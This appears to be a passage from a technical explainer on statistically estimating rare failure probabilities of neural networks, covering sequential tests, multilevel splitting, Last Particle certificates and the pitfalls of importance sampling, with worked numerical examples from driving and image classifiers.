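A plan that allows no failures supports the same claim, $p$ below 0.001 with 99% confidence, after 4,603 clean draws. The ratio test needs only 500 more, and it lets the tester continue after a failure without invalidating the result. The no-failure plan is an extreme case of the ratio test. If the tester sets $p_1$ to zero, the first failure makes the ratio zero, and it stays zero however many clean draws follow.

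### A network at the wheel

So far each draw has been one noisy image. Statistical model checking applies the same tests to a whole system's behaviour over time. Each draw is now a simulated run of the system, and $p$ is the probability that a run breaks a given rule. The engineer simulates many runs, checks whether each one broke the rule, and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether $p$ exceeds a threshold.

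This suits a network that steers a car. Such a network works in a closed loop, where its steering changes the car's position and therefore its next input. One wrong output may be harmless, while a series of small errors may end in a crash, so testing single images can't show whether the car stays on the road. The frames within a run depend on each other, but separate runs are independent if the simulator starts each one afresh.

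Legay and Delahaye explain that the method can handle black boxes and systems with infinitely many states, where exact methods fail, because it only requires running the system. One limitation for driving is that every uncertain event in the simulation must have a probability. If the model allows another driver either to brake or not, the engineer must assign a probability to braking before the test can begin, and the result depends on that probability.

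Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, tried this on Racetrack, a simple driving game on a grid. The car picks one of nine accelerations at each step, and on the slippery road each choice has a 20% chance of having no effect. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It receives the car's exact position and speed and the distances to the walls, so it does no perception. They started the car at rest in each cell of the map and ran enough simulations to estimate the chance of a crash to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

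On the smallest map, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but on the other two it exceeded 0.5 over large areas. The tests also uncovered faults that did not show in the training statistics. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, the average score on the large map rose slightly, but the chance of reaching the goal fell below 25% in one area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began its training at the starting line found the bottom route first and never learned the top one.

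When Gros and colleagues enlarged the map until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per starting point barely increased. The quality of the network mattered more. Poorly trained networks almost always crash and well-trained ones almost always arrive, so both need few runs. Half-trained networks need many more because their results vary most. These early tools needed a formal model of the environment. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, has since adapted the approach to Gymnasium, a common programming interface for training such agents.

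Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic simulation in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They tested the neural controller that comes with the MetaDrive driving simulator on routes built from straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, with 1,000 runs per route. One rule forbids the car from staying below a set low speed for more than three consecutive steps. The controller broke this rule in 32.5% of runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, and in 56.9% of runs on a route with a straight road, a roundabout and a curve. Nobody had trained it to obey the rule, so these figures show what the method can measure but are weak evidence of the controller's quality.

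Their main concern was how long the simulations took. In 15 minutes the computer finished 753 runs of one four-part route, but only 20 runs of a route that shuffled three kinds of road. With 20 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about ±0.30, and one of their estimates was off by 0.275. They therefore simulated each type of road separately and combined the results, reweighting the runs to account for the state in which a car leaves the previous stretch. The combined estimates were mostly within 0.08 of the full simulations, but one was off by 0.116, and the method provides no way to detect such errors.

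This study fixed its sample size at 1,000 runs in advance, but a sequential test could have needed far fewer. In a sequential test of $p = 0.1$ against $p = 0.01$ with both error rates at 1%, a controller that breaks the rule in 32.5% of runs would fail after about nine runs on average. Sequential tests help most when each run takes a lot of time or computation and the system's failure rate is far from the threshold.

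### Two tests built for image networks

Baluta and colleagues based their tool, PROVERO, on the same observation. The user sets a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the tool returns "yes" if $p \le \theta$ and "no" if $p > \theta+\eta$. It gives no guarantee when $p$ lies between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, as in the indifference region of the ratio test.

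PROVERO begins with tests that have a wide gap between the two values they compare, because these need few samples. To decide whether $p$ is below 0.1, it might first test whether $p$ is below 0.03 or above 0.06, and then whether it is below 0.15 or above 0.25. If the true $p$ is 0.3, the tool can stop after the second test. If a test is inconclusive, the tool halves the gap and moves closer to the threshold, until only the narrow test between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$ remains. Each test has its own chance of error, so PROVERO divides $\delta$ by the largest number of tests it could run. The same correction would have made the stated confidence valid for the 14 attempts. With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$, 99% confidence and a true $p$ of 0.3, the tool needs 4,246 samples, while the direct estimate needs 55 million.

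The tests covered 38 networks, of which 33 were small classifiers of handwritten digits with 3,000 to 90,000 hidden units and five were large ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million. On the small networks, with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average, 687 times fewer than the direct estimate. On VGG-16, with both parameters at 0.001, it used about 658,000 samples per photograph, which takes about 33 minutes at 3 milliseconds each.

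The factor of 687 overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the direct estimate uses far more draws than necessary. A "yes" with these settings rules out only values of $p$ above $\theta+\eta = 0.0011$, which is eleven times the stated threshold. The no-failure rule supports the same claim at 99% confidence after 4,185 draws without a failure. The ratio test, with the same two values of $p$ and the same error rates, accepts after 4,593. According to PROVERO's formulas, a network that never fails goes through ten unsuccessful attempts to reject it and one final test, about 83,100 draws in total. The median in the experiment was 83,121, so the typical image got no benefit from early stopping. PROVERO rejects bad networks quickly but is slow to accept good ones, which are the kind a manufacturer hopes to be testing.

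Baluta and colleagues also found, for each image, the largest noise limit at which PROVERO still returned "yes". This limit correlated strongly (about 0.85) with the smallest disturbance that two standard attacks needed. Random noise can therefore show which images are hard for a given network, but it cannot show that the network would withstand an attack.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, took a different route and replaced Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a fixed $n$, with an adaptive version that holds at every sample size at once. Its margin is wide enough to cover every possible stopping point:

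$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

After each batch, the tool compares the observed failure share $\hat p$ with a tolerance $\tau$. It certifies the image if $\hat p + \varepsilon(n) \le \tau$, rejects it if $\hat p - \varepsilon(n) > \tau$, and otherwise draws more samples. It counts a disturbance as a failure if any class probability moves by at least half the gap between the top two classes. This criterion counts every label change and also some disturbances that leave the label unchanged, so a certificate bounds $p$, but a rejection doesn't prove that $p$ exceeds $\tau$.

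PRoA samples realistic changes to a camera image, including rotation, shifts, zoom, blur and changes of colour or brightness. The tests covered three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and four larger networks on 500 ImageNet pictures, with $\tau$ at 5%. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the tool certified 54% of the pictures for a ResNet-50 under rotation and 17% under blur. The reported average ranged from 2,420 to 9,950 samples per picture and was lowest for blur, because the network fails so often on blurred pictures that the tool can reject them quickly.

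At this confidence level, a picture needs at least 6,913 samples for a certificate even if nothing fails, compared with 449 under the exact no-failure rule. Most of the difference comes from the Hoeffding bound, which needs 4,605 samples in its ordinary one-sided form, without early stopping. Allowing testing to stop at any time adds only about 50% to that. The tolerance is also generous for a car, since a network that fails on just under 5% of disturbed copies could still receive a certificate.

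Researchers have since applied adaptive bounds to models other than classifiers. Zhao describes a 2024 method that tests image generators by combining the adaptive Hoeffding inequality with early stopping. The method compares the images a generator produces before and after small changes to the characters of a prompt.

### Bounds that hold whenever the tester stops

The adaptive inequality is an example of a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% interval keeps its promise only at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each draw, and in at least 95% of experiments every interval in the series contains the true value. In symbols, the change is only in the position of "for all $n$":

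$$\text{for all } n:\; P(p \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad P(\text{for all } n:\; p \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Because the guarantee covers all the intervals in the series at once, the tester can pick any of them. Howard and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds under any stopping rule, including one made up during testing. The tester can also resume after stopping, without setting a final sample size.

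This is possible because the ratio $\Lambda_n$ stays the same on average when the true violation probability is $p_0$. Each draw multiplies the ratio by $p_1/p_0$ with probability $p_0$ and by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$ with probability $1-p_0$, and the average of these factors is exactly 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who starts with one coin and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. A tester who rules out $p_0$ when the ratio first reaches $1/\alpha$ does so wrongly with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the test goes on. Applying this rule to every candidate value and keeping those not yet ruled out after each draw gives the confidence sequence.

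What remains is to choose $p_1$. A single value works well if the guess is good. Averaging the ratio over many values removes the need to guess, but the bound becomes wider. With all values between 0 and 1 weighted equally, the upper bound after $n$ clean draws is

$$p_U = 1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For the 10,000 clean copies of the pedestrian photograph, this bound is 0.0012, four times the fixed-sample bound of 0.0003. Putting more weight on small values of $p$ would narrow the gap. Howard and colleagues report a smaller gap for averages in general. One of their confidence sequences stays less than twice as wide as the usual normal-approximation interval while the sample size grows 100,000-fold.

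*Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes these exact sequences from asymptotic ones, which rely on the normal approximation and so are a poor choice for rare failures.

A confidence sequence also gives the team with 14 attempts a valid way to continue testing. The team keeps every draw and tests $p_0 = 10^{-3}$ against $p_1 = 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, so it may stop after 3,327 clean draws, plus 2,557 for each failure. With 13 failures so far, it needs about 36,600 clean draws in total. If the network's true $p$ is 0.001, the chance that it ever passes is at most 5%, however long the team tests.

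## How does multilevel splitting reach failures that plain sampling misses?

Stopping a test early saves draws, but it doesn't make failures more frequent. If the pedestrian network mislabels one noisy copy in a billion, plain sampling still takes about 100 billion draws to estimate $p$ with a relative standard error of 10%. It records only whether each copy passes or fails, and almost all of them pass. But a copy with a score of −0.4 came much closer to being mislabelled than one with a score of −3.1. Multilevel splitting uses such near misses to move the sampling towards the failures.

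### A product of moderate probabilities

The tester sets a series of rising thresholds for the score, called levels, which end at zero:

$$-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0.$$

A copy cannot reach one level without also reaching every lower one, so the violation probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

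If each factor is 0.1, nine levels are enough to reach a $p$ of $10^{-9}$, and each factor is easy to estimate. Among 10,000 copies that reach one level, about 1,000 will also reach the next, and the standard error of that share is only 3% of its value.

Webb and colleagues trace multilevel splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on the transmission of particles. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) credits Au and Beck with bringing it to rare-event estimation, where engineers call it subset simulation. The tester needs a way to choose the levels and a way to draw copies that have already reached a given level. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) notes that for a fixed number of levels the estimate varies least when all the conditional probabilities are equal. The tester can't arrange this in advance without knowing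 how the scores are distributed, so the adaptive version takes its levels from the samples.

### The adaptive algorithm

Webb and colleagues adapted this version to neural networks. For the pedestrian photograph, with invented scores, it runs as follows:

1. Draw $N = 10{,}000$ noisy copies from the input model and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores and set the next level at a quantile $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, this is the score of the 1,000th best copy, say −2.4. The running estimate of $p$ is now 0.1.
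3. Discard the 9,000 copies below the level. Refill the set to 10,000 by picking at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 survivors, so that each survivor appears about ten times.
4. Move every copy by $M$ small random steps that never take it below the level, so that the duplicates drift apart.
5. Compute the new scores and return to step 2, multiplying the running estimate by 0.1 each time. Once the 1,000th best score is above zero, set the level to exactly zero and multiply by the share of copies that reach it.

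If the algorithm passes eight levels in this way and 3,200 of the 10,000 copies then score above zero, the estimate is $0.1^8 \times 0.32 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$.

Step 4 does most of the work. Without it, the set would contain only copies of the original 10,000 images, and no score could rise above the best of them. The steps follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one can evaluate but not draw from directly. From the current image $x$, the algorithm proposes a slightly different image $x'$ with probability density $g(x' \mid x)$ and accepts it with probability

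$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{q(x')\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x') \ge L_k\}\; g(x \mid x')}{q(x)\; g(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

If the algorithm rejects a proposal, the image stays as it was. Under a uniform input model, with steps equally likely in both directions, the algorithm accepts any proposal that lies inside the input region and at or above the level, and rejects all others. After enough steps, the images are distributed as if the tester had drawn them from the input model and kept only those that reach the level. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size separately for each image so that the algorithm accepts roughly 23% of that image's proposals. Steps that are too small barely change the image, and the algorithm rejects nearly all steps that are too large.

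If the network never breaks the rule in this region, the algorithm would run forever, because its levels would approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore added a floor, $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below the floor. A result of zero means that the estimated failure probability is below $P_{\min}$, so failures may still be possible. A positive estimate always comes with images on which the network fails, and developers could add these to the training data.

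### What nine levels cost

For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the algorithm needs nine levels. At every level, it moves each of $N = 10^4$ images $M = 1{,}000$ steps, and each step calls the network once to compute a score. The total is $9 \times 10^4 \times 10^3 = 9 \times 10^7$ calls.

The accuracy follows from adding up the errors of the levels. In the ideal case, where the steps produce perfectly fresh and independent images, the squared relative error is

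$$\delta^2 = \frac{\ln p}{\ln \rho}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{N\rho} = 9 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000} = 0.0081,$$

so the relative standard error $\delta$ is 9%, or 3% per level multiplied by the square root of nine. Plain sampling needs about $1/(\delta^2 p) = 1.2 \times 10^{11}$ calls for the same accuracy, about 1,400 times as many. In reality the images at one level remain somewhat correlated. As Walter explains, Au and Beck's version of the formula multiplies the squared error by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures this correlation, so 9% is the best that one can hope for.

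The advantage depends strongly on how rare the failures are. The next table gives the number of calls needed for a 10% error under the same ideal assumptions, with $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 steps per level and a computer that processes 10,000 images a second:

| Violation probability | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 100,000 (10 seconds) | 8.1 million (14 minutes) |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million (2.8 hours) | 32 million (54 minutes) |
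| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion (116 days) | 73 million (2 hours) |
| $10^{-12}$ | 100 trillion (317 years) | 130 million (3.6 hours) |

With these settings, splitting needs more images than plain sampling until $p$ falls to a few in a million. Below that, each time $p$ drops by a factor of ten, plain sampling needs ten times as many images, while splitting needs only one more level and the extra images to keep the total error at 10%.

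### Tests on networks with known answers

Webb and colleagues used CollisionDetection, a formal verification benchmark, because they needed cases in which they could check a tiny $p$ by other means. Its network has six inputs and a few dozen units, and predicts whether two car trajectories collide. The network is small enough for formal verification to determine whether it can break each of the benchmark's 500 rules. It can break 172 and always satisfies the other 328.

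They ran splitting on all 500 rules with the settings of the worked example and compared it with plain sampling of $10^{10}$ inputs per rule. Both methods returned zero for all 328 unbreakable rules. Plain sampling also returned zero for eight of the 172 breakable rules, whereas splitting found a counterexample for all 172. By the rule of three, $10^{10}$ sampled inputs without a failure put $p$ below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for each of the eight. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two estimates agreed closely, and 30 repeated runs of splitting gave almost the same values.

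A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. This is a little unfair to plain sampling, since an easy rule that fails once in a thousand draws needs about 100,000 draws, not ten billion. The eight rules whose failures plain sampling missed are better evidence for splitting, because plain sampling could have found those failures only with more computing time.

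Webb and colleagues also tested the method's settings. Larger values of $\rho$ discard fewer images at each level and in theory reduce the random error. In practice, values of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer failures, and they settled on 0.1. The number of steps made little difference at $\rho = 0.1$ but mattered much more at higher values. Changing $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 had no visible effect.

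Images proved harder than trajectories because they have many more input values. On a small network for handwritten digits, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 pictures have about four times as many values, and the algorithm needed more steps for similar results. The largest test used a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes. Graphics memory limited the set to 300 images. Splitting took between 5 and 15 minutes per estimate, plain sampling with five million draws took about an hour, and the results agreed. Five million draws can't measure a $p$ much below $10^{-6}$, so this agreement doesn't show whether splitting is accurate for rarer failures in the DenseNet. With only about 30 survivors per level, even the ideal formula gives a relative error of about 42% at $p = 10^{-6}$, which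 is good enough to find the order of magnitude but too coarse to rank two similar networks.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist disturbances of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At several points during training, they estimated the violation probability $p$ for 50 test pictures, with a floor of $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Under noise of up to 0.2, $p$ fell during training, although the training did not target noise that strong. Under noise of up to 0.3, robustness began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data. The verifier used for comparison ran out of graphics memory at both noise limits. An engineer could use such curves to decide when to stop training, although nobody could check a value like $10^{-100}$ by plain sampling.

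### Replacing only the worst copy

Webb and colleagues' estimate has no confidence level. The Last Particle method, which Guyader and colleagues introduced in 2011, provides one. It replaces only the worst image at each iteration instead of the worst 90%, so the number of replacements follows a known distribution.

Suppose the tester draws one noisy copy of an image, replaces it with a random copy that scores higher, then replaces that one with a random copy that scores higher still, and so on. Let $r$ be the probability that a random draw from the input model scores higher than the current copy. The next copy is drawn at random from the group that scores higher, so it is equally likely to have any rank within that group. Each replacement therefore multiplies $r$ by a random number $U$ that is uniform between 0 and 1. This adds $-\ln U$ to $-\ln r$, and $-\ln U$ has an exponential distribution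 with mean 1.

The copies reach the failures when $-\ln r$ passes $\ln(1/p)$. The steps have exponentially distributed lengths with mean 1, like the gaps between events in a Poisson process, which models events that occur at random at a constant rate. The number of replacements before the first failure therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean $\ln(1/p)$. For $p = 10^{-9}$ the mean is 20.7 replacements, whereas plain sampling needs a billion draws on average to find a failure.

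With $N$ copies, the method always replaces the one with the lowest score, and the total number of replacements $R$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. Each replacement removes the lowest of $N$ copies, so it multiplies the running estimate by $1 - 1/N$:

$$\hat p = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{R}.$$

If fresh copies are independent, this estimate is correct on average. Bréhier and colleagues proved the same for any fixed number of replacements per round, and showed that, with a large set of copies, replacing one at a time gives the smallest variance and needs the least computation. The improvement is moderate. Reaching the worked example's 9% error takes 2,558 copies and about 53,000 replacements. At 1,000 steps per replacement, that is 53 million network calls, compared with 90 million for Webb and colleagues' version.

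The known distribution also gives a confidence interval. Walter derives one for a run with at least ten copies and a $p$ of at most $10^{-3}$. For a reasonably large $N$, its 95% limits are approximately

$$\hat p \,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\hat p)}{N}}\right).$$

With 100 copies and an estimate of $10^{-9}$, the interval extends a factor of 2.4 in each direction. This takes only about 2,100 replacements, and safety engineers often accept less precision. Replacing one copy at a time leaves a parallel computer mostly idle, but Walter also showed that the tester can run several small groups of copies on separate processors and add up their replacements.

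### A test with a stated error

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the Poisson argument into a pass-or-fail test. The tester chooses a critical probability $p_c$ and an accepted error $\alpha$. If the true $p$ equals $p_c$, the method should reach a failure after about $N\ln(1/p_c)$ replacements and rarely needs many more. The tester therefore sets a limit $m$ large enough that a network with $p = p_c$ would reach $m$ replacements without a failure in only a share $\alpha$ of runs. The network passes if no failure appears by then. If all copies score above zero earlier, the test stops and returns an estimate of $p$.

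The limits, as Tit and colleagues calculated them, are small:

| Copies $N$ | Critical probability | $\alpha$ = 10% | $\alpha$ = 1% | $\alpha$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{-10}$ | 56 | 64 | 69 |
| 2 | $10^{-30}$ | 154 | 167 | 177 |
| 10 | $10^{-10}$ | 251 | 267 | 280 |
| 10 | $10^{-30}$ | 726 | 754 | 774 |
| 20 | $10^{-10}$ | 489 | 512 | 529 |
| 20 | $10^{-30}$ | 1,430 | 1,470 | 1,499 |

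These numbers are counts of replacements, and each replacement takes $t$ calls to the network, where $t$ is the number of random steps that move the new copy away from its starting point. With two copies, $t = 50$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the test for $10^{-10}$ needs at most about 3,200 calls. Plain sampling needs 46 billion draws without a failure to support the same claim. Lowering the critical probability $p_c$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-30}$ multiplies the number of calls by only 2.6, because the number of replacements grows with $\ln(1/p_c)$.

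To make a fresh copy, the method picks one of the other copies at random and applies a move that preserves the bell curve. For an image $X$ described by independent standard normal values, and fresh noise $Z$ of the same kind, the proposal is

$$X' = \frac{X + \sigma Z}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

Dividing by the square root keeps the spread of the values unchanged. The method keeps $X'$ if its score is above the current level and otherwise keeps $X$. It repeats this step $t$ times. For uniform noise, it also converts each normal value into a uniform one. The strength $\sigma$ sets how far each proposal moves, and the method tunes it to hold the rejection rate steady.

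Tit and colleagues report using four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from using about 2 copies and 50 steps, where Webb and colleagues used about 1,000 of each, and very little comes from replacing one copy at a time. Two copies are enough for the pass-or-fail test, because its limit $m$ allows for the large random variation, but they give a very poor estimate of $p$. With two copies, each replacement halves the estimate. At $p = 10^{-9}$ the number of replacements has a standard deviation of 6.4, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 80.

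Using few copies also makes the test reject many networks that meet the critical probability. With $N = 2$, $\alpha = 1\%$ and a critical probability of $10^{-10}$, the Poisson distribution implies that a network needs a failure probability $p$ of about $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$ for an even chance of passing, nearly 7,000 times lower than required. With 20 copies, $p$ only needs to be about 13 times lower than required. Tit and colleagues regard a small $N$ as acceptable because they compare the test with formal verification, where any certificate for a network that can fail counts as an error. A manufacturer who only has to meet the critical probability would want more copies.

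### Certificates for digits and photographs

Tit and colleagues compared their test, Last Particle, with DeepPoly, a sound verifier that calculates a guaranteed range for the network's output, on handwritten digits. They ran Last Particle with two copies, 40 steps and a critical probability of $10^{-35}$. At the smallest noise limit, 0.015, DeepPoly proved the rule for 82% of cases and Last Particle certified 99%. At a limit of 0.1, DeepPoly proved it for 22% and Last Particle certified 85%. Last Particle took about a second, and DeepPoly took 6 to 9 seconds.

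DeepPoly proves that a region contains no bad images, while Last Particle certifies only that they are extremely rare. In the cases that only Last Particle certified, DeepPoly's range may have been too wide, or the network may fail on a tiny fraction of the region. Some of these certificates may also be wrong, as a few were on the ACAS Xu networks.

The ImageNet experiment used 100 photographs that the network under test had labelled correctly, two copies, 20 steps and a critical probability of $10^{-15}$. The noise was uniform:

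| Noise limit | MobileNet certified | MobileNet calls per image | ResNet-50 certified | ResNet-50 calls per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 | 81% | 1,537 |
| 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 | 71% | 1,434 |
| 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 | 59% | 1,160 |

Each image took between 14 and 34 seconds on one graphics processor. The average number of calls falls as the noise grows, because the network fails more often and the test stops as soon as it reaches the failures. Plain sampling would need $3 \times 10^{15}$ draws without a failure to show that $p$ is below $10^{-15}$, which would take about 9,500 years at 10,000 images a second.

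The certificate takes so little computation because it assumes that a limited number of random steps can produce a fresh sample, an assumption plain sampling does not need. Tit and colleagues prove that the error $\alpha$ approaches its stated value exponentially fast as the number of steps $t$ grows, but the proof does not give the number of steps a particular network requires. For each network, it is an open question whether 20 random steps are enough to produce a fresh ImageNet photograph, which has well over 100,000 values. With too few steps, the copies stay close to where they started and may never reach the failures.

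### Using the gradient

A random step in an image with thousands of values usually changes the score very little, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. The network's gradient, computed by backpropagation, gives the direction that raises the score fastest. Webb et al. and Tit et al. both suggested replacing their random steps with gradient-based ones. This would require access to the inside of the network, whereas their original methods need only its outputs.

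*Neural Bridge Sampling* shows how to combine gradients with levels. Ordinary splitting treats all images above a level alike and rejects all those below it, so the cutoff itself gives a moving image no direction. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) replaces the hard cutoff with an exponential weighting that favours inputs closer to failure, and sharpens it from one stage to the next. The estimate is again a product, now of the ratios $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$ between the total weights of neighbouring stages, with a final correction for the part of the last distribution that actually lies in the failure region:

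$$p = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}}\cdot \bar w.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average correction over images drawn at the last stage. An image's correction is its density under the input model divided by its last-stage weight if the network breaks the rule on it, and zero otherwise. The moves follow the gradient with added randomness, which avoids much of the wandering of a plain random walk.

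Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, built an estimator of this kind for neural networks. They argued that earlier work treated classifiers as black boxes and so ignored gradients, which any modern network can provide with little extra computation. A gradient still takes more computation than an ordinary call to the network, so the method is more efficient only if better search directions save enough steps to make up the difference.

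An adversarial attack uses the gradient even more directly, by following it straight to an image on which the network fails. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* uses attacks to decide where to sample. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q'$, chosen so that failures are common. It corrects for the change by weighting each failure by $q(x)/q'(x)$, the ratio of the input's probability density under the original input model $q$ to its density under $q'$. If an image is a million times as likely under $q'$ as under $q$, a failure on it counts as one millionth of a failure.

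This removes the need for levels, but it depends on a good choice of $q'$. If the attack finds one cluster of bad images and misses another, the samples will be concentrated in the wrong place. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on how effective the attacks are and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Webb and colleagues had already rejected importance sampling in 2018 because it scales poorly with the number of input values.

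### Learning the score

All these methods need a score that rises steadily on the way to a failure. The difference between logits is a natural score for a classifier, but there is no equally obvious score for how close a conversation is to making a chatbot give a harmful answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the score from examples. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers so that failures and normal cases lie in different areas. A "ruler" then measures how close a new input lies to the failures, for instance by its distance from the centre of their cluster. The algorithm then runs ordinary splitting with the ruler's value as the score and $\rho = 0.1$.

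The test of SCARCE used 100 images of handwritten digits, each with a reliable reference value from a million noisy copies. The average violation probability was 0.00403. The SCARCE estimates averaged between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.0096, more than twice the reference value. The average error per image was 400 to 500 times smaller with SCARCE than with the standard version. However, a failure rate of 0.004 is high enough for plain sampling to measure to within 10% with about 25,000 draws. The experiment therefore shows that a learned score can be accurate, but doesn't test it on the rare failures that splitting is meant for.

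The second application estimates how often a language model's users obtain a forbidden answer when only a small share of them are attackers. The region defined by the ruler only approximates the real failures, so the estimate needs a correction. If the region has a probability of 0.001, 90% of it consists of real failures, and it contains 75% of all real failures, then the corrected probability is $0.001 \times 0.9/0.75 = 0.0012$. With the best ruler, the average relative error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Failures were rare in this test mostly because the assumed share of attackers was as low as one in a thousand, while the attacks succeeded in 5 to 25% of cases.

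The correction has to be fitted to labelled examples from the target distribution. When Wang, Dong and colleagues applied the same score to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with a newly fitted one. Training the encoder for a learned score also requires examples of failures, and a very reliable network produces hardly any. Attacks could supply them, but the score would then describe the failures that the attacks find.

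SCARCE also has a guarantee that holds at whatever level the tester stops. It applies the gambler's argument used for confidence sequences to the ratio between the running estimate and the true probability of the levels passed so far. If each level's estimate is not too high on average, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the running estimate never exceeds $1/\delta$ times the true value. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value. This does not give a car maker the upper bound on $p$ it needs, because the estimate can still be any amount below the true value.

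## What can make a rare-event estimate too low without warning?

Overestimating $p$ creates unnecessary work for the manufacturer, but underestimating it may put a dangerous network on the road. Plain sampling often underestimates the probability of rare failures because it usually finds none, but the tester knows that after $n$ draws without a failure, $p$ could still be about $3/n$. A method that steers its samples towards failures can return a small estimate with a narrow error bar even when none of its samples landed where most of the failures lie, so the tester gets no warning that the estimate is too low.

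### Reweighting and the missed region

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q'$ that favours failures and weights each failure by $q/q'$. The estimate is the average weight over all draws, with a weight of zero for inputs that pass:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{q'(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i)\ge 0\}, \qquad x_i \sim q'.$$

Suppose a system's input is a single number $x$ with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails only when $x$ is above 4.75. Then the failure probability $p$ is $1.02 \times 10^{-6}$. The tester draws from a normal distribution with the same width but centred on 4.75, so half of the draws fail. A failure at $x$ has the weight $e^{11.28-4.75x}$, which is 0.0000126 at 4.75 and smaller for larger $x$. With 10,000 draws, the relative standard error is 2.3%. Plain sampling would need about 1.8 billion draws to reach the same error.

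Suppose that the system also fails when $x$ is below −3.72. This second region has a probability of $9.96 \times 10^{-5}$, so the true $p$ is 99 times as large as before. But a draw from the curve centred on 4.75 falls below −3.72 with a probability of only $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$. A tester who doesn't know about the second region therefore reports the same estimate as before.

| Where the tester samples | Typical estimate from 10,000 draws | Reported relative standard error |
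|---|---|---|
| Around 4.75 only | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.3% |
| Half around 4.75, half around −3.72 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3.0% |

The tester calculates the error bar from the same draws, so it can't reveal the mistake. Another common diagnostic, the effective sample size, converts the weighted failures into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones. Here it is about 1,570, which looks adequate.

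The estimate is still correct on average. In about one run in 8 trillion, a draw would land in the lower region with a weight of at least 3.7 trillion, and the tester would report a "probability" of at least 370 million. These absurdly high estimates offset those from all the other runs, which are 99 times too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this example in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The system fails above a threshold $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the tester samples only around $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows and failures become rarer, the true relative error of the estimate grows exponentially, but the relative error calculated from the samples almost always grows much more slowly, so the estimate looks efficient. In a follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*,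 Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that seeing more failures does not by itself make an estimate better than one from plain sampling.

### Finding every region

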